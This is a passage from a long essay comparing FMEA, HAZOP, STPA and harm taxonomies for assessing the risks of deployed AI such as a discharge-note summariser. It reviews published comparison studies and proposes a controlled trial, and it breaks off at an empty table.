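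Their criticism is too strong if it covers loss scenarios, which can include as many interacting factors as the analysts think of. But it does fairly apply to the table of unsafe control actions, which doesn't prompt analysts to consider two actions together. At the hospital, a pharmacist might approve the drug list at noon, the consultant might change a prescription at one, and the doctor might sign at two because the screen shows "checked by pharmacy". Each would have acted reasonably on what they knew. An analyst who examined the three actions separately might not notice that the pharmacist's approval came before the change.

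### The findings side by side

All three methods identify the blood-thinner error in both settings, but they point to different things the organisations could change. The FMEA points mostly to faults in single steps, such as a document the software does not collect. The HAZOP adds deviations that a team might not think of unprompted, and the STPA adds management decisions and missing feedback. Some of these differences come from the choice of what to study. An FMEA team that treated appeals as a step could also have discovered that handlers never hear the outcome.

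None of the three analyses found that the summariser might work worse for some groups of patients or claimants than for others. A harm taxonomy would have listed this possibility for both organisations. A constructed example can illustrate the kinds of findings each method tends to produce, but only experiments with real teams can show how many hazards each one finds.

| Approach | Hospital | Insurer |
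|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A dose is lost because it appears only on a scanned chart; the software does not collect nursing notes | Two similar numbers on a form delay payment; the order to stop a drug is on the last page of the file |
| HAZOP | The note contains another patient's drugs; the note arrives after the family doctor renews a prescription | The refusal letter omits the evidence; the summary gives diagnoses without dates |
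| STPA | The sign-off screen hides the chart; the software sends an uncorrected version; management ends the second check too soon | Handlers never learn the outcome of appeals; the daily target leaves no time to read the papers; a hold outlasts the fraud check |
| Harm taxonomy | False information, overreliance, loss of privacy, worse service for some groups | The same |

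## The theoretical case for each approach

The argument for STPA begins with accidents in which nothing broke. The Mars Polar Lander spacecraft had to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas argue that no component failed and that the fault lay in the design of the whole system.

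Older methods divide a system into parts, study each part and combine the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the parts operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together, there are no feedback loops, and the interactions can be studied in pairs. They think electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions, but systems with a lot of software do not.

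The discharge notes could easily violate the condition that components behave the same alone as they do together. Suppose the hospital finds that the model makes a serious error in 2% of notes, and that doctors in a separate trial catch 90% of such errors. Multiplying 2% by the 10% they miss suggests that 0.2% of notes will keep a serious error after review. The vendor then halves the model's error rate to 1%. Doctors now see so few errors that they check less carefully and catch only 40%, so the share of notes with a missed error rises to 0.6% even though the model makes fewer errors.

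### From aircraft to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe's example is software that predicts crime. Developers may adjust the model until its outputs look statistically fair, but police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will still make more arrests there. Those arrests then become training data for the next model, so the bias returns through a process that no test of the model would cover. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) uses the same argument to criticise an international report.

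Dobbe also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many went into debt and lost their homes. He argues that the system lacked a process model that included what a false accusation does to a family, and that officials would naturally have identified the hazard with such a model.

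That is easier to say afterwards, because at the time someone would have had to name "a family loses its home" as a loss, and an agency worried about fraud might have listed only the money it was paying out. Dobbe warns that system safety methods can entrench existing power relationships, and he wants vulnerable people to have a say in the design.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) uses an analogy with aviation to argue that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not aircraft in general. Khlaaf also borrows the term "operational design domain" from driverless cars, where it describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets.

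Khlaaf also argues that a system can do what its designers intended and still be unsafe, because the intention may be harmful. For example, if an insurer wants quick refusals, a summariser that supplies reasons for them is working as intended but may harm the people refused.

### The case for starting from a list

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, "strongly recommend" taxonomies but only "encourage" the use of STPA, mainly because STPA takes so long to learn and apply. They wrote for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and selected ten techniques from more than 100 used in other industries.

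These ratings do not determine which approach suits a hospital. Koessler and Schuett were concerned with catastrophes that affect society as a whole. They also see the two techniques as useful at different stages, with taxonomies helping a company identify risks and STPA helping it examine whether its controls would work, and they advise companies to use several techniques together.

The best argument for a taxonomy is that it includes lessons from other deployments. A hospital that has used a summariser for three months has had few accidents to learn from, whereas a good taxonomy draws on years of problems with many products. For example, the summariser might serve some groups worse than others. A better diagram of the discharge process would not necessarily have revealed this risk, because the team also needed to know that language models often have this weakness.

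A shared taxonomy also makes products easier to compare, because it limits assessors' freedom to choose how finely to divide the risks. Koessler and Schuett point out that ratings depend on this choice. A vendor that splits "false information" into ten entries can give each a lower rating than a competitor gives to the single entry.

Taxonomies also take little training to use. A company can turn one into a checklist and have every department complete it, without waiting for a few specialists. But Koessler and Schuett warn that staff may fill in checklists superficially, and that checklists tend to miss dangers nobody has thought of. More open-ended questions would help, but answering them well takes more expertise. The simplest lists therefore need the least training, but are also the least likely to reveal new dangers.

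### The case for FMEA and HAZOP

Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI. Hardware parts wear out or break at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software fails because of its design, so engineers learn little about what to fix from its failure rate, and analyzing parts individually misses how they interact. Koessler and Schuett left out FMEA and HAZOP because they are hardware techniques that may be too simple for catastrophic risks. They added that companies should reconsider such methods if AI becomes part of critical infrastructure.

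This objection is stronger against failure rates than against the methods themselves. The hospital's FMEA team found that the software does not collect nursing notes, which is a design fault rather than a random failure. HAZOP relies even less on the assumption that parts break, because it looks for deviations.

A more serious criticism, from Thomas (2024), is that dividing a system into its functions does not help analysts find a function that is missing or one that is unsafe as designed. The hospital's flow diagram has four steps, from collecting the record to sending the note, but no step in which the family doctor reports a mistake to the ward. The FMEA team therefore had no row in which to ask how that step could fail. An STPA analyst would be more likely to notice the gap, because STPA requires analysts to look for missing feedback.

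The older methods, FMEA and HAZOP, are easier to adopt than STPA. Many hospitals already have staff who know FMEA, and in a HAZOP only the leader needs to be an expert in the method. For years, STPA's procedure was less settled. In 2012, Thomas described its use as ad hoc in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. The 2018 STPA handbook gives detailed steps, though Koessler and Schuett still wrote in 2023 that there was no standardised approach.

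FMEA also ranks failures, which helps a team decide where to start. A hospital that can make only three changes has to choose which ones, and STPA gives it little help with that. Dobbe would reply that a low probability does not make a system safe. Khlaaf keeps a risk index that combines severity with probability, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to determine the probabilities for AI. Still, managers who receive an unranked list will rank it anyway, perhaps by cost or by who complains most. The FMEA scores may be crude guesses, but a pharmacist can at least see and dispute them.

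### Complete relative to the diagram

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA covers "all potential causal factors in losses" because it includes software and people. They also reason that STAMP covers chains of failures as well as other causes, so tools built on it can include every result of the older methods. But a team may not find everything its theory covers. In the constructed example, the HAZOP team used the guide word "other than" to identify a possible error, a note containing another patient's drugs. The STPA analysts could have reached the same error from their first hazard, but their scenarios did not include it.

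The four types of unsafe control action cover every way a command can be unsafe, but only for commands in the diagram. The hospital's diagram shows management approving new versions of the model but leaves out the vendor. If the vendor replaces the model without asking management, no row in the table covers it. The analysts might still think of it when they write loss scenarios, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

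The number of possible contexts also doubles with each yes-or-no fact that could matter, so ten such facts about the patient and the ward give 1,024 contexts for a single signature. Software could list them all, but people would still have to choose the ten facts.

Leveson herself has defended the more modest claim that a thorough analysis can prevent whole classes of accidents, even though engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). For example, if the sign-off screen marks every difference between the draft and the medication chart, the doctor has a chance to catch a stopped drug whatever the cause. This is a good reason to use STPA even if the analysis is incomplete.

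### Harms that nobody controls

Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly enough to include regulation, insurance, the courts, culture and self-interest. An analyst could therefore draw a control diagram of a whole labour market, with the government at the top.

STPA can cover some cultural harms. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied it to storyboard artists' use of image generators and listed loss of creativity and loss of diversity among the losses. They recommend taking such losses from existing harm taxonomies, among other sources. Starting from the losses, they could identify people whose decisions mattered, such as the developers who set a safety filter's threshold and the artists who write the prompts.

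The method fits less well when the harm comes from many deployments at once. Suppose most insurers buy the same summariser, and it misreads the same rare diagnosis everywhere. Each insurer's diagram would show its own refusals, but none would show that a patient with that diagnosis cannot escape the problem by changing insurer. A regulator could draw a larger diagram and perhaps require insurers to test for shared errors, so this harm could still have a controller.

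It is harder to find a controller for a gradual fall in medical secretaries' wages, or for doctors' writing becoming more alike. Leveson and Thomas say that control involves purposeful decisions to achieve goals, and usually supervision. Thousands of hospitals each decide to buy a summariser, but none is trying to manage secretaries' wages nationally. An analyst could give that responsibility to a ministry, but an unsafe control action such as "the ministry adopts its policy too late" would be too vague to guide anyone. With a taxonomy, the analyst can at least record such a harm without having to name a controller.

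### Breadth without causes

A hospital that ticks "effects on employment" in a harm taxonomy still does not know what to do about them. Khlaaf similarly argues that trying to list every possible harm does not show how a harm would arise in a particular domain, how likely it is or how to look for it.

But people can sometimes reduce a harm without knowing its cause. Dulac and colleagues observe that a ship can carry lifeboats even though nobody has predicted every way it might sink. They meant this as a defence of safety engineering, but it also supports taxonomies. An insurer that knows only that summaries may be false can set up a quick appeal process that will help claimants whatever caused the error. This works less well at the hospital, where a patient may bleed before anyone can correct the note.

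Khlaaf's own solution is partly another taxonomy, but it classifies settings instead of harms. It covers the application, the people involved, the places where a problem can enter the system, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the organisation's assets. The assessor considers how these combine. In one worked entry, about a skin cancer classifier, the cause is training data that represent some groups poorly, the trigger is use on darker skin, and the effect is that the classifier may miss a cancer. A list can therefore lead an assessor to causes if its headings require a description of the deployment.

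For a single application, however, the main subcategories under the other four headings give 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations. No team will discuss them all, and a team's judgement about which to skip may matter as much as the taxonomy.

### Predictions that evidence could check

The arguments lead to different expectations about what teams will find:

- **STPA against the older methods.** If Leveson and Thomas are right, an STPA team should find every relevant hazard that an FMEA or HAZOP team finds, plus others in which no part failed. Koessler and Schuett report a rival view, that STPA may find different causes and not simply additional ones. A relevant hazard that only the FMEA team found would count in favour of that view.
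- **The importance of the setting.** The arguments of Dobbe and Khlaaf imply that analyses of one model in two settings should differ in ways that change what each organisation does. If the two analyses led to nearly the same safeguards, one general assessment might be enough.
- **The value of a list.** People who start with a taxonomy should find more harms to groups not represented in the room than people who start with a blank diagram. Later incidents should also fit its entries, but almost any incident fits "false information", so a fair test would count only entries specific enough to have changed a decision.
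- **Ease and ranking.** Newly trained FMEA and HAZOP teams should finish useful analyses sooner than newly trained STPA teams. The failures that FMEA teams rank highest should later cause more harm than those they rank lowest, unless the teams have already fixed them.
- **Completeness.** Two STPA teams working from the same diagram should produce similar unsafe control actions. If their results diverge when each team draws its own diagram, the findings depend heavily on a step that the four categories do not cover.

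## Experiments that compare the methods

Much of the evidence in STPA's favour comes from people who helped to develop it. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes several examples. Fleming and colleagues applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and identified 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analysis documents. Ishimatsu and colleagues applied it to an unmanned cargo spacecraft, and reported that it identified every cause in the earlier fault tree analysis and some new ones. Leveson co-authored both studies. In each, STPA was also the second analysis of the system, and a second team may notice things the first missed, whichever method it uses.

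Researchers elsewhere have since run comparisons of their own, nearly all of them on vehicles and machinery.

### A classroom experiment

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA and FMEA with fault tree analysis, in which analysts start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart with some experience of embedded software. Only five had studied safety analysis before.

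The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a controller for train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. This spread any differences between the groups evenly across the methods. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to write safety requirements for the software. A requirement for the door controller might be that the doors stay closed until the train has stopped.

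| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement reported | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no independent list of real requirements, so they calculated the "recall" figures in the first row by dividing each method's count by the total for all three methods. The three averages add up to exactly 1, which could happen only if no two methods ever produced the same requirement, or if the researchers counted a requirement again each time another group reported it. The second explanation is much more likely, since the groups were studying the same doors and brakes. The 44% is therefore STPA's share of the total output, not the share of real requirements it found. It would be no lower if all three groups had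 missed the same fatal flaw in the train doors, and it doesn't reflect whether the requirements were correct.

STPA's lead over FMEA was smaller when the researchers counted types of requirement, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs. They took the types partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that FMEA was the more efficient method because it took 22 minutes less. However, on these averages the STPA groups produced about 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups in about 23% more time, so they produced slightly more requirements per minute. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their 120 minutes and might have found more requirements with more time.

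Each average comes from only three group reports. The differences in output were statistically significant, but one unusual report could have changed them considerably.

The experiment is a fair test of how beginners manage, because the students all had the same training and few had habits from an older method to unlearn. They rated the three methods about equally easy to use and understand, which is mildly encouraging for organisations that worry about how long STPA takes to learn. But they knew the train doors only from documents and a short video. Hospital staff new to hazard analysis would know the discharge process very well, and might do much better than students with any of the methods. The experiment also can't show how STPA would compare with FMEA done by an experienced team that has years of failure records to consult.

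### One braking system, two analysts

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One of the researchers had analysed the system with STPA in an earlier study. A colleague who had not seen those results then carried out an FMEA from the same documents. The first researcher matched the results of the two analyses, and the second checked the matches.

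The STPA identified 22 hazards and the FMEA 21, in about the same time, though nobody measured it precisely. According to the researchers' summary, 13 hazards were on both lists, 9 were found only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA. Their detailed mapping, however, shows 11 found only by STPA. The counts differ because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA failures, so the overlap is 11 entries on the STPA list and 13 on the FMEA list. This difference hardly matters here, but it could matter when comparing a method that encourages broad entries with one that encourages narrow ones. If each row of the mapping counts as one hazard, there were 30 in all, of which STPA found 22 and FMEA 19.

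Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find did not hold in this case. Only the FMEA included an attacker whose device poses as one of the system's sensors and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. The failure to switch had the joint highest risk priority number in the analysis (80 out of a possible 125, because the scores ran from 1 to 5). Only the STPA listed automatic braking when there was nothing to brake for.

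A better STPA might have included the failed switch to manual braking, since the driver's braking is a control action. The STPA analyst had at most five years of relevant experience, while the FMEA analyst had about twenty years in industry. With one analyst per method, it is impossible to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

In theory, STPA should do best on hazards that arise from interactions, and Sulaman and colleagues found slight support for this. Two of the 11 hazards that only STPA found involved interactions between components, compared with none of the 8 that only FMEA found. STPA also gave more detailed causes, particularly for signals that arrive late or corrupted. But five of the hazards that only FMEA found involved software, which some STPA advocates had said older methods could not handle.

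The researchers classed none of the hazards from either analysis as human error, and they suggest this is because the driver had too small a part in the system. The study is therefore a poor guide to discharge notes, where much of the danger depends on what a doctor reads before signing.

Stålhane and Sindre's experiment is more relevant to that question. They compared FMEA with misuse cases, descriptions of how the use of a system could go wrong. According to Sulaman and colleagues' summary, misuse cases were better for finding failures in how people interact with a system, and FMEA was better for finding failures in the system's inner workings. So what an analysis finds may depend heavily on the kind of description the team starts with. For example, a hospital team that starts with a diagram of the software will probably find faults in the software.

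### Comparisons with HAZOP

Comparisons of STPA with HAZOP have been less quantitative. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, studied a plan for driverless machines that carry containers around a port, on roads they share with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. After agreeing on a description of the system, a team of three researchers used STPA and a separate team of two used HAZOP. The teams took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios. Many of these involved commands that came late or in the wrong order, which both methods prompt analysts to consider.

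The researchers judged the methods by the participants' experience and chose not to compare the numbers of scenarios, so results described as "mostly similar" could still differ in a few important ways. They expected such differences where a system does what its designers intended and still causes harm, as with the insurer's target of 60 claims a day. They also found that STPA made analysts state the context in which a command was dangerous, while HAZOP emphasized that context less.

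STPA required more of its users than HAZOP did, because all participants had to understand its terms and the basics of control engineering. Heikkilä and colleagues also found it very difficult to draw the control structure without a detailed description of the system. A hospital that buys a language model from a vendor may have the same difficulty.

In *Hazard analysis*, Sultana, Okoh and colleagues (2019) investigated whether STPA could replace HAZOP for ship-to-ship transfer of liquefied natural gas. They concluded that STPA complements HAZOP, but warned that they had studied only one case. In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun and Li (2021) compared the four methods for analysing automatic emergency brakes. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, traces how ordinary variations in different activities can combine. Sun and Li assessed the methods with a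 theory of why people accept and use new technology. This assessment can help a company predict whether its engineers will adopt a method, but not how many hazards they will find with it.

*A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* (Gomola and Utne, 2024) lists further comparisons on ships, mobile robots and underwater vehicles. Several of the researchers who made these comparisons preferred STPA but still recommended using another method alongside it. This advice is sensible, but it is weak evidence that the methods have different strengths. Researchers will recommend combining methods whenever each analysis finds something the other misses, and that could happen even if two teams used the same method.

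### Do two teams find the same hazards?

In a 2009 test in England, two teams from different hospitals in the same National Health Service trust each carried out an FMEA of the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into five main steps, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it. Each team then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams also scored the failures so differently that they would have prioritized different ones.

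The small overlap suggests that both teams missed many failures. One team found 17 of the other's 50 failures, or 34%. If its own list of 50 also covered 34% of all possible failures, the total was about 147 (50 ÷ 0.34), and the two teams together had listed only 83 of them. This estimate is rough. If some failures are obvious to everyone, the overlap is larger than chance would produce and the true total is higher. If the teams described the same failures in different degrees of detail, some matches may have gone unnoticed, which would make the true total lower.

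The result also means that the unmatched hazards in the braking study can't simply be credited to the methods, because two people who had both used FMEA on the brakes might well have disagreed just as much. The hospital teams both used FMEA and shared 17 of 83 distinct failures (20%). The two braking analysts shared 11 of 30 (37%), although one used FMEA and the other STPA. The systems and the people were too different to compare these percentages directly.

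Agreeing on the process was also not enough to make teams agree on the failures. Teams using STPA may likewise reach different findings even when they start from the same control structure. STPA's four types of unsafe control action and HAZOP's guide words are more specific prompts than "how could this step fail?", and may make teams more consistent. None of the comparisons above tested this, because none had two teams apply STPA, or two teams apply HAZOP, to the same system.

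Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the two antibiotic analyses with three years of the trust's incident reports. The teams had foreseen the types of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The remaining two were prescriptions for the wrong route (the way the drug enters the body).

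The prompts in HAZOP and STPA should both lead a team to consider an omitted dose. But the teams might have overlooked this failure for reasons unrelated to their method, such as thinking missed doses too ordinary to mention, so it isn't certain that either method would have done better. Incident reports are also an imperfect standard, because a forgotten dose may be easier to notice afterwards than one that was slightly too high.

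The FMEA scores did not match the incident reports well either. The teams expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams rated the severity of most failures between 5 and 7 out of 10, but the reported incidents had caused little or no harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst outcome, whereas the staff had seen what happened. There were too few incidents to show whether the highest-ranked failures would eventually have done the most damage, but the mismatch gives a hospital reason to check its scores against its own records before acting on them.

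The researchers also asked 56 health professionals who had not been on the teams to review the findings. Only three replied, all consultants. One pointed out that the teams had missed important failures, including those in checking for allergies and in recording a patient's weight and age. Outside reviewers can therefore catch failures that a team misses, but the low response suggests that hospitals may struggle to find such reviewers.

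Teams can disagree without either being wrong. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis*, staff at two institutions rated the possible failures of the same radiotherapy technique, whole-body irradiation with cobalt-60. The ratings varied between professions and between institutions, and the differences between institutions often reflected different ways of working. This supports Dobbe and Khlaaf's view that a technology needs a separate assessment in each setting. But with only one team in each setting, it is hard to tell how much of a difference comes from the setting and how much from the team.

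### What a direct trial would need

None of these comparisons tested a harm taxonomy against STPA, HAZOP or FMEA, and none involved a language model. The container carriers were autonomous, and the automatic brakes relied on software to detect objects, but Sulaman and colleagues assumed a simple version of that software. Gomola and Utne combined STPA with a taxonomy that guided the search for failures in a ferry's navigation system, but it classifies the ways software can fail rather than harms to people.

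A direct trial could use the summariser from the constructed example. Researchers would install it in a test version of the hospital's discharge process and in a test version of the insurer's claims process. At each site, they would assign teams at random to one of six conditions:

- no method, only a description of the deployment and a request to list what could go wrong
- a harm taxonomy, such as the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository
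- a tool such as Farsight or AHA!, which suggests possible harms for a particular AI application
- FMEA
- HAZOP
- STPA

The comparison needs the teams without a method because a doctor, a pharmacist and a technician who spend two days in a room together may find hazards just by talking to one another. If the STPA teams did no better than these teams, the hospital could skip the training.

Every team would need people who know the work, and each team with a method would need a leader trained to use it. All teams should have the same documents and the same limit on hours, including training. The limit should be generous, because a short one would penalise methods that start slowly. Teams should not see one another's work. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* took this precaution when comparing two methods on a design for an autonomous ship.

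Researchers can plant known hazards in the test versions and measure each team's recall, the share of planted hazards that it finds. A test version might omit doses that appear only on scanned charts, send the family doctor an uncorrected version of the note, or produce worse summaries when the consultation took place through an interpreter. *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* is a partial precedent. In that study, 18 participants from industry and academia applied two kinds of fault tree to aviation problems. The researchers counted correct and incorrect solutions and found no significant difference between the two kinds.

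The choice of planted hazards could decide the result. If most of them involved missing feedback, STPA would probably do best, and if most were harms to particular groups, the taxonomy would have an advantage. Advocates of each approach should therefore propose an equal number of hazards before the trial begins. The teams would also find real hazards that nobody had planted, and independent experts could judge which of those were relevant.

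Scoring should be blind, but a judge could easily recognise an STPA finding by its wording. An assistant should therefore rewrite all the findings in the same plain style and combine duplicates by a rule the researchers fixed in advance. Two judges would then compare each finding with the key without knowing which method produced it.

The experimenters would also need a rule for vague findings. Otherwise, a taxonomy team could get credit for most of the faults in the answer key by writing "the summary may contain false information". The judges might count a finding only if someone at the site could use it to look for the fault. This rule favours the more detailed methods, so the experimenters should also publish the results under a more lenient rule.

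**Enough teams.** The members of a team influence one another, so the number of teams matters more than the number of people. Suppose that recall varies between teams with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and that the researchers want to detect a difference of 15 points between two methods. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level of significance, they would need roughly this number of teams for each method:

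n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (12 ÷ 15)² ≈ 10

A correction for small samples raises this to 11. Six conditions at two sites would then require 132 teams, or 528 people in teams of four. A trial of STPA against a taxonomy alone would require 44 teams, or 176 people, which is still more than eight times as many as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had.

Several teams would use the same method at each site, so the researchers could separate the effect of the setting from ordinary disagreement between teams. Suppose two STPA teams at the hospital typically share 40% of their findings, while a hospital team and an insurer's team share 10%. The 30-point gap would indicate how strongly the findings depend on the setting. If two hospital teams shared only 12%, most of the difference between the sites would be ordinary disagreement. With a taxonomy, the figures might be 80% and 75%, because all the teams choose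 from the same entries. The taxonomy would then be very consistent but almost insensitive to the setting.

A list of hazards doesn't help if managers ignore it or fix the wrong things, so the researchers could also test the changes each list leads to. They could give each team's list to a manager who may make only three changes, then run the same set of test records through the altered process. At the hospital they would count the wrong notes that doctors sign, and at the insurer the valid claims that handlers refuse. An STPA team might find the most hazards, but an FMEA team's ranking might still lead its manager to changes that prevent more of these errors.

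Such a test would work for harms that appear quickly and inside the process. It could not measure a slow loss of skill among doctors who no longer write their own notes, or the effect on secretaries' jobs. For those harms, the trial would have to rely on the experts to judge whether a team's concern was realistic.

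## Trial analyses of AI products by researchers

Several groups of researchers have tried the methods on AI products. Their trials illustrate what each method reveals when a system contains a machine-learning model, and how analysts combine the methods with harm taxonomies. The trials can't establish which method finds the most hazards, because they had no competing teams to compare and no list of known hazards to check the results against.

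### An image generator for artists

In the most detailed trial, *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied unmodified FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product, which produces pictures from a written prompt. They wanted to see whether the methods would identify social and ethical harms as well as technical faults. They assembled a plausible product from interviews, published research and the public description of how Google filtered the training data for its image model Parti, rather than examining one company's product.

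Fifteen professional artists from six countries took part in workshops, and eight people who had developed image models, evaluated them or managed their release gave interviews. The lead author then carried out an FMEA and an STPA for each of three scopes, and three co-authors commented on the drafts. The six analyses took 10 to 12 hours each, or 60 to 72 hours in total, not counting the workshops and interviews.

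The first scope was data processing, in which engineers filter captioned images to make a training set. The second was model integration, in which a company combines the image model with a filter for prompts and another for finished images. The third was use, in which a filmmaker makes a storyboard for a client.

| Scope | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Example from the FMEA | Example from the STPA |
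|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 22 | 22 | The language filter removes new English words | Filtering requirements reach the product team too late |
| Model integration | 14 | 16 | The prompt filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters | New filters are not ready when the product launches |
| Use | 11 | 9 | The artist selects a picture that could harm a particular audience | The filmmaker gives up after the first few prompts produce poor pictures |

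Both columns total 47, but this does not show that the methods are equally good, because the lead author chose where to stop. The STPA of data processing covered four of six control actions, and the FMEA of use covered three of seven steps. Unlike Sulaman and colleagues in their study of the braking system, the researchers did not match the two lists entry by entry, so it is unknown how many findings were unique to each method.

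The FMEA of data processing covered six filters. The lead author considered whether each might not work at all, remove too little or remove too much, which gave 18 failure modes, and added four in which a filter did something unintended. These categories closely resemble the HAZOP guide words "no", "less", "more" and "other than". Twelve of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical consequences, such as a model reproducing sensitive data. The other ten concerned performance, such as a training set too small to produce good pictures.

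The scores had the weakness that Wheeler describes. A complete failure to filter out sensitive data scored 10 × 4 × 2 = 80, while a filter that also removed harmless data scored 8 × 7 × 2 = 112. A team that started with the highest score would therefore address the small training set behind the second problem before the complete failure to filter.

### New words and late requirements

One of the filters removes captions that are not in English. Rismani and colleagues point out that it may also remove English captions containing words that are new or that only certain social groups use. Each picture is removed from the training set along with its caption, which leaves the model fewer examples to learn the word from. New words often come from historically marginalised groups, so artists from those groups may find that the product draws their ideas badly or not at all. Testing the finished model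 with ordinary prompts would not reveal this problem.

Both the FMEA and the STPA led to this finding. It is a good reason to study the process around a model, but not to choose one method over the other.

Only the STPA identified the hazard of late requirements. In its control structure, a "responsible ML team" decides what the filters must remove, and a product team builds them. If the requirements arrive after the product team has prepared the data, the necessary filters will be missing even though each team has done its work properly. The researchers linked this delay to all three of their data-processing hazards: a training set with low-quality text-image pairs, one with harmful content, and one that represents too narrow a range of people and things. They suggest that such problems rarely appear in published research because companies keep their internal processes confidential.

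The FMEA came close to identifying the delay. It listed "no requirement to filter data" as the cause of a missing filter, and an analyst who asked why there was no requirement might have discovered the delay. But the FMEA started from a list of filters and had no row for the handover between the teams, whereas an STPA analyst has to consider "too late" for every control action.

That advantage depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. In *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022) also applied STPA to developing a model, but decided that the timing category was not useful there. They had drawn the developers as a single team that controls each phase of the work, so no team had to wait for another. Rismani and colleagues drew two teams, and the delay between them was one of their most interesting results. Neither diagram is wrong,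 but an analyst who started from the simpler one would probably have missed the late requirements.

The STPA of model integration also found missing feedback. The product team adjusts the image model but never sees which pictures the filter rejects, so it may keep adjusting the model without learning which unsafe pictures the model produces.

All of these findings fall within the boundaries the researchers set, which excluded a prominent dispute about image generators. Rismani and colleagues report that artists worry about companies using their work as training data and about losing their livelihoods. But the researchers' first scope began after the company had obtained the images, and their six losses (creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation) did not include an artist's income or control over existing work. The taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues includes economic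 loss, so the researchers might have caught the omission if they had finished by checking their losses against that list.

### Harm taxonomies as a source of losses

In the second part of the workshops, a researcher presented that taxonomy's five types of harm to the artists. Under the protocol, the artists worked in five groups, one for each type. They described how such harms might arise in their own work and suggested harms that the taxonomy lacked. Their answers went into both the FMEA and the STPA, along with the interviews and the published research. Five of the study's six authors had also helped write the taxonomy.

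The study therefore doesn't separate the effects of FMEA and STPA from those of the taxonomy. Rismani and colleagues write that they followed the FMEA procedure strictly and did not take failure modes from the literature, but an analyst can't easily set aside what five groups of artists have just said about representational harm. To learn how much the taxonomy contributed, the researchers would have needed a second set of workshops without it.

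Jatho and colleagues used the same taxonomy more openly when they studied a risk score that many US states use to combat prescription drug abuse. Software estimates from a patient's records how likely the patient is to misuse drugs such as opioids, and doctors and pharmacists consult the score before they prescribe or dispense. Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert spent two weeks on the analysis. With the taxonomy's help, they listed about 30 losses, including some that a traditional safety team might have missed, such as pharmacies turning away a patient in pain as a suspected addict.

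Jatho and colleagues then condensed the 30 losses to five to make the analysis manageable. The first list had mentioned survivors of sexual assault, and poor patients whose payment method might raise their scores. The final list replaced them with "disparity of benefit or harm", divided into allocative, representational and quality of service, the same taxonomy headings that had helped the team think of those patients. A developer who received only the final list would not know whose scores to check.

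In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA for AI in a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which makes taxonomies part of the procedure. They included taxonomies because engineers have usually applied STPA where people agree on what counts as unsafe, such as a plane crash, and no such agreement exists for AI. But they found that the relevant losses vary too much between systems for one standard list, so PHASE also directs analysts to the regulations for the system's industry and to research with the communities the system affects. The analysts still choose which losses apply.

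The guide grew out of analyses of three systems, with these losses:

| System | Losses |
|---|---|
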